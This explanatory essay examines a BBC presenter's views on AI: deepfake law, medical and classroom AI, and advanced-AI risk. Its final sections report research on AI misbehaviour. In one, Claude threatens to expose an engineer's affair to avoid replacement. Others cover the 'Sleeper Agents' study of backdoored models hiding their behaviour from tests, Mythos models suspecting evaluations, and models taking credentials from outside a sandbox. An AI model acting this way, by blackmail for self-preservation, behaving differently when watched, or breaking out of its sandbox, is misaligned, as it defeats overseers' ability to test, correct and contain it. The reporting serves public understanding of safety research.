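In the ruling, Mendez suggested that California could write a narrower law against speech that actually interferes with voting, or against false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. This helps Hare's case, because the danger she put first is the one American legislators have the best chance of regulating. But such a law would miss subtler discouragement, like a fake of a candidate insulting their own supporters, which contains no false statement about how to vote.

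A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes after a complaint, according to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes* (2024). Newsday called this requirement the first of its kind in the country. Elon Musk's social network, X, was among the law's challengers, and Mendez ruled against the state in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He found that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, The Washington Times (2025) reported. California appealed that September. Both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no ruling by August.

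### Bots, platforms and trusted institutions

In the October edition Hare also asked why people would stay on social media filled with bots. So far most have stayed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted 3.29 billion daily users across its apps in September 2024 and 3.54 billion a year later. Some people left X for its rival Bluesky after the election, but leaving is hard when friends, customers and the school parents' group are still on the old site.

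This supports Leahy's point about incentives. Platforms make money by selling advertising, so a fake that holds someone's attention earns them money much as a genuine video does, while checking material costs money. TikTok planned to cut around 300 jobs from its trust and safety team in Dublin and rely more on AI, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, which summarises a newspaper report of July 2026. TikTok said that automated systems had removed 97% of the content it took down early that year, but that figure doesn't include everything the systems missed.

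Leahy's other remedy, trusted institutions, is attractive because audiences can't rely on their own ability to spot fakes. EU DisinfoLab also describes a survey in which nearly 1,000 people in Britain compared panellists' real on-air answers with AI impersonations. They rated the impersonations as more authentic, although about half of them did not match what the panellist had said.

But institutions can mislead people without AI. In November 2025 the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned after criticism of a *Panorama* programme. Its editors had joined two parts of a Trump speech, spoken more than 50 minutes apart, so that they sounded like one passage. The footage was genuine, so a deepfake detector would not have caught the edit. A full provenance record might have shown the cut, if the BBC had published one. Leahy's and Taylor's positions are closer than they seem, because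 people can trust a signature only as much as they trust the organisation behind it, and an organisation is easier to trust when outsiders can check its work.

### The Jamaica fakes and AI reconstructions

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and AI-generated videos of the disaster spread almost at once, including one of sharks in a hotel swimming pool. AI Decoded discussed them in its drones edition, which TheTVDB dates to 1 November. Hare said that fakes like these pollute the information people need in an emergency.

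Her argument holds even if nobody believed the sharks were real. People who have seen several absurd fakes may doubt a genuine video of a flooded road, and officials have to spend time denying the fakes. Jamaica's information minister asked the public to rely on official channels. Many of the videos still had the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which again shows how little a watermark helps once people are frightened or entertained. It is harder to show that the fakes put anyone in danger. More than half a million Jamaican customers had lost electricity, so worried relatives abroad probably saw more of the videos than people in the storm's path.

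In the same edition Hare accepted AI reconstructions in journalism if they are disclosed. This is consistent with her worry about Jamaica, where she objected to material that passes for a record of events. *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary, digitally replaced the faces of gay people fleeing persecution and told its audience so. Viewers could see the witnesses' expressions without learning who they were. *Roadrunner*, a 2021 film about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, used an AI copy of his voice to read words he had written but never recorded. The film did not tell viewers which lines were synthetic, and many people were angry when the director mentioned the AI voice in an interview.

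However, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found in 2023 that readers trusted news less when it was labelled as produced with the help of AI, so a newsroom that discloses its use of AI may be trusted less than one that hides it. A caption at the start of a report also doesn't help someone who sees only a 20-second clip of the reconstruction on another site. To meet Hare's condition, a newsroom would need a label that stays on screen throughout, or a provenance record that survives copying.

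### The Varoufakis edition

AI Decoded returned to deepfakes on 17 January 2026 with "AI Stole My Face", about the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Hare co-hosted the programme in this period and may well have taken part, but TheTVDB names only Varoufakis, and no remark in the episode can be reliably credited to her.

Varoufakis's experience is still a useful test of Hare's position. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, Varoufakis (2026) recalls that a colleague congratulated him on a video talk about geopolitics. He realised it was a fake when he noticed his blue shirt, a present from his sister-in-law, which only he or his family would have recognised as a clue. When he complained, the platforms took fakes down, but new copies appeared at once. Removal after a complaint, which California tried to require for election deepfakes, is slow when people can make another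 copy in minutes.

This remedy may not work at all when the speaker is invented, because there is no real person to notice the wrong shirt and complain. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) reports on political videos whose presenters are synthetic "experts".

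## Hare on practical uses of AI and the dangers of advanced systems

Hare was more hopeful about AI in medicine than in politics. In early 2024 she welcomed a stethoscope that detects heart disease, a prosthetic hand that learns its user's movements, the use of AI to discover drugs, and better data on women's health. A stethoscope or prosthetic hand has a narrow job, so it is much easier to test than a chatbot.

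### Hands, drugs and women's health

Sensors in a prosthetic hand of this kind pick up the faint electrical signals from muscles in what remains of the arm. The wearer tries to make each grip several times while software records the signals and learns which pattern goes with which grip. When a pattern recurs, the hand makes the matching grip. Wearers of older electric hands have to learn to control everything with one or two muscles.

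Levi Hargrove and colleagues compared the two methods in 2017 with eight people who had lost an arm above the elbow, and the learning system did better on practical tasks. The trial was very small, and all eight had undergone nerve surgery that makes the signals clearer. Good control alone may not keep people using an artificial arm. Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau reviewed 25 years of research in 2007 and found that 23% of adults with electric arms had stopped using them.

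Regina Barzilay, the programme's guest in February 2026, helped produce one of the best-known examples of AI in drug discovery. She and her colleagues tested 2,335 molecules to see which stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then trained a model on the results. The model ranked about 6,000 existing compounds, and the researchers tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory. About half worked. One of them, named halicin, cured mice of infections that resisted other antibiotics. Screening compounds with a model saves a lot of laboratory time, but trials in people still take years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach patients. A few AI-designed drugs have reached trials in people. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine reported encouraging results for a lung disease drug in a trial of 71 people.

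Hare's interest in women's health data is well founded. In 2020, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues trained models to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, varying the share of men and women in the training set. The models were less accurate for whichever sex was underrepresented. Better data on women would therefore help them even without improvements to the software.

### The stethoscope in the NHS

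When Hare praised the stethoscope, researchers at Imperial College London were already giving a device of this kind to family doctors. O'Hare reports in *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* that their trial, TRICORDER, had £1.2 million from the National Institute for Health and Care Research and used the Eko DUO, which was already on sale. The doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then check the recordings for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

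The researchers randomly assigned whole practices, rather than individual patients, to receive the stethoscope or carry on as usual. Ninety-six practices with about 702,000 patients received it, and 109 with about 851,000 did not. Doctors could use it on any patient they chose. According to the trial's published design, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the researchers mainly wanted to know whether practices with the stethoscope would diagnose more heart failure, and whether fewer of their patients would learn they had it only after an emergency hospital admission.

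Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* summarises a trial in *The Lancet* in which practices with an AI-enabled stethoscope did not diagnose more heart failure than other practices. Their rate was 0.94 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. The trial was large enough to make an overall increase of more than about 2% unlikely.

Doctors found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure and three times as many irregular rhythms among the patients they actually examined with the device, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*. But doctors are more likely to use a heart-failure detector on a patient who is breathless and has swollen ankles, so some of the difference is probably due to their choice of patients. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

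The practices also hardly used the stethoscope. In a year, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, covering less than 2% of the practices' patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, blamed the extra steps it added to appointments and its poor connection to patients' electronic records. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors used the device routinely.

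Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or scan. NHS breast screening has an even higher share of false alarms, as only about one in four women called back after a routine mammogram has cancer. The programme accepts this because follow-up tests identify who has the disease. However, follow-up tests cost money and worry people, so they are worth it only if the device finds patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed.

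AI Decoded covered the stethoscope on 20 September 2025, three weeks after the researchers had presented their results at a cardiology conference. StatsChat (2026), a blog by statisticians in New Zealand, points out that press reports at the time relied on that presentation, and that the full paper came later. TheTVDB's description of the edition refers to NHS doctors who "successfully developed" the stethoscope. These were almost certainly the Imperial team, who were mainly testing whether a commercial product worked in ordinary surgeries. No known transcript records what Hare said in that edition, if she took part. Her hope of 2024 was reasonable, but so far the device has helped the patients in the headline figures more than the practices as a whole.

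### Shakespeare in the classroom

Hare's fullest report on a practical use of AI is her film about education, shown on 7 June 2025. She made it at a trade fair in London's ExCeL centre, where she tried products that companies hoped to sell to schools. One was a room with giant screens that took her on a virtual visit to an Arctic research station, a trip that would cost far too much to make in person with 25 children. She chose a corridor on a floor plan, hit the screen when it didn't respond, and inspected a boat, plainly enjoying herself.

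Her other main demonstration was an avatar of Shakespeare made by 2wai, a company that was working with BT to bring its products into English schools. The film presented it as "the ultimate homework hack". According to the edition's transcript, the avatar was assigned a sonnet about loving AI but sometimes doubting the hype as homework, and produced the whole poem at once. When it was asked how much Shakespeare would love watching AI Decoded, it replied, "my heart would brim with excitement".

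Jonathan Knapper, 2wai's chief technology officer, said the aim was to give children a tutor their families could not otherwise afford. Pupils already ask Google and ChatGPT homework questions that teachers never see. With 2wai, the school receives a transcript, so a teacher could notice the next day that half the class had misunderstood *Romeo and Juliet*.

In the studio Hare said she had been sceptical and would always prefer children to go to books first. But she said Elizabethan English can be intimidating, and if the avatar helped them get into Shakespeare, "why not?" She then asked who would pay for it. Britain was closing libraries, she said, and many teachers were buying school supplies with their own salaries. To her the avatar felt like "a Ferrari when what kids need are basics".

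Gary Shoefield, a television producer who represented 2wai alongside the actor Calum Worthy, more or less accepted the comparison. He said they were making the best product they could while keeping it "very affordable", and he encouraged governments and even royal families to provide it cheaply or free. He added that the avatars speak 80 languages, so they could help pupils who get less attention because they don't speak the language of the school. This is a good point, since few schools could hire tutors in even ten languages. But he gave no price, so Hare's objection stands, because a school can't tell whether an avatar is worth more than a shelf of books without knowing how many books the same money would buy.

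Hare pointed out that rich families have always bought tutors, and said that if a tool could give any child the same boost, "I'm all for it." But she didn't want it to replace teachers in the classroom, or parents and grandparents helping with reading and maths at home. Worthy, whose mother was a teacher, said 2wai wanted to support teachers too. They may still disagree in practice, because a school short of money may use a cheap AI tutor as a reason not to hire a teacher, whatever its maker intended.

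Her worry that most children no longer read has some support. In 2025 fewer than one in five British children aged 8 to 18 told the National Literacy Trust that they read daily in their free time. But this doesn't mean a talking Shakespeare will get them to read the plays. Shoefield, who had a product to sell, described great excitement when BT tried the avatar in a classroom, but excitement on the first day is weak evidence of learning.

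Mairead Pratschke, an adviser on digital education, gave a better example from Harvard University, where physics students learned more with an AI tutor that teachers had designed around their own methods. When Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils AI help with maths, the design of the tool made a large difference. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice sessions but 17% worse than pupils without AI when they later took an exam alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. An avatar that writes a pupil's sonnet on request is closer to the ordinary chatbot, and Hare could have pressed 2wai harder on this.

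To reduce cheating, Hare wanted fewer assessments that students can fudge and more that make them show what they can do. Her example was French, which a person can either speak fluently or not. Pratschke advised teachers not to use software that claims to detect AI writing, because it wrongly flags people's own writing as AI-generated, especially when they write in a second language. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that people had written for an English test for foreign students. An oral exam avoids the problem but takes teachers' time, one of the basics that schools lack.

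Pratschke also said the avatar reminded her of Character.AI, which young people were using for emotional support as well as homework. In November 2025, 2wai returned to the programme with an app for making interactive copies of dead relatives. A lifelike character can keep a child interested in *Macbeth*, but it could also keep a grieving person talking for much less healthy reasons. Hare's comments on that edition are not on record.

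### Models that behave well when tested

In the education edition, Pratschke said that the chatbot Claude had "misbehaved on a fairly grand scale". She probably meant a test that its maker, Anthropic, had published two weeks earlier. The test placed the model in a fictional office, with information that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The presenter asked whether Pratschke meant hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. She said the problem went further, and explained misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

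Hare had discussed an earlier study of this problem in early 2024. In "Sleeper Agents", published that January, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when a cue in the request suggested that the model was in real use rather than being tested. They then gave the models standard safety training, which rewards good answers and corrects bad ones. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers tried to provoke the bad behaviour and train it away, some models became better at recognising the exact cue, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the cue appeared.

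The study showed that if a model became deceptive, through sabotage or an accident of training, the usual methods might neither remove the behaviour nor reveal it. It did not show that models become deceptive by themselves, because the researchers had planted the behaviour. The finding complicates Hare's principle that the makers of a system remain answerable for it, since a company's system could pass all the usual tests without the company knowing it was deceptive. One answer, in keeping with her comparison of AI to aircraft, is that a company should not sell a system it can't adequately check.

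That April, other Anthropic researchers found that they could detect the planted behaviour quite reliably from patterns of activity inside the models. They warned that behaviour that developed naturally might not be as easy to detect.

### Extinction and present harms

Hare gave her clearest recorded view on AI and human extinction outside AI Decoded, in BBC News' *AI could lead to extinction, experts warn*. At the end of May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hare complained that the signatories were still building the technology and seeking investment, which was "not really a mitigation strategy". She suspected that talk of the distant future helped companies keep making money while AI was already causing discrimination, misinformation and interference in elections. But she did not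 dismiss the longer-term danger, saying, "I would like to have us thinking about both."

The presenter later summarised her as having said that worried developers "should just stop", which went further than what she had said in the interview. Her criticism was fairer to some signatories than to others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed and kept building AI, but Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent signatories, had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

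Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, took a harder line on AI Decoded, where she argued that worry about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task, distracts from nearer risks. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this idea in experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This supports Hare's answer of "both" as far as the public is concerned. Alegre could still be right about governments, which have limited time to legislate and can be lobbied.

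In October 2024 Hare remarked on Bill Gates's change of tone about AI, though it was not his only one. In 2015 he said he did not understand why some people were not concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In July 2023 he wrote that the risks were real but manageable. By then Microsoft, which he co-founded, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. This fits Hare's suspicion about money, but Gates could instead have changed his mind after seeing what the systems could do.

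### The later editions

Much less information is available about the 2025 and 2026 editions that dealt directly with advanced AI. No known transcript shows what Hare said in the superintelligence edition of 5 July 2025. According to TheTVDB's description of it, some experts see a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2047. That date matches a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although the two questions sound very similar. A viewer who heard only the 2047 date would have thought the experts far more certain than they were.

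No remarks by Hare are on record from the 18 October 2025 edition with Connor Leahy either, and BBC News' *Is AI an Existential Risk?* does not list her as a participant. Leahy has long argued that companies are racing to build systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Banning particular misuses, as in Hare's fork example, would not stop a system that nobody controls. In the same 26-minute edition, Marc Cieslak showed software from Google DeepMind and the start-up Odyssey that generates immersive worlds from a short prompt. The two items suit the programme's aim of covering risks and benefits together, although Leahy could only describe the danger, not show it on screen as Cieslak did with the software.

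Hare co-hosted the edition of 8 November 2025. BBC News' *Stephen Fry Meets Godfather of AI* (2025) says that she and Christian Fraser discussed chatbots with Fry and Yoshua Bengio, including whether people should form emotional attachments to machines. Her questions and opinions are not available. Fry and Bengio shared a concern that advanced systems may not align with human values. Earlier that year Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. He hopes it could also block dangerous actions by other AI. Hare complained that the signatories of the extinction statement offered no plan. Bengio, who signed it, now has one, though nobody yet knows whether it will work.

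Hare does not appear to have been in the spring 2026 edition on Claude Mythos. BBC News' *Is Anthropic the new Dr Frankenstein?* (2026) lists Fraser, Cieslak and Priya Lakhani, with the podcaster Scott Galloway as guest. Anthropic had said that the model found thousands of hidden flaws in widely used software and was too dangerous to release. The BBC's episode list used this judgement as a title, "The AI Too Dangerous to Release". Such an announcement is both a warning and an advertisement, so someone who doesn't sell the model needs to check it. In this case the danger was real, as the UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that an early version of Mythos could break into a small, weakly defended test network, which no model had done before.

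Tests of later Mythos models are relevant to the worry that Hare discussed in 2024. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In "Sleeper Agents", the researchers had to train their models to distinguish testing from real use. Mythos 5.2 suspected tests without such training, although suspecting a test does not mean that it behaves worse outside one.

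Mythos 5.2 appears to behave better than Mythos 5. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), reported on tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could come partly from better training and partly from the model behaving more carefully when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic says the model's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because it often infers that it may be being tested.
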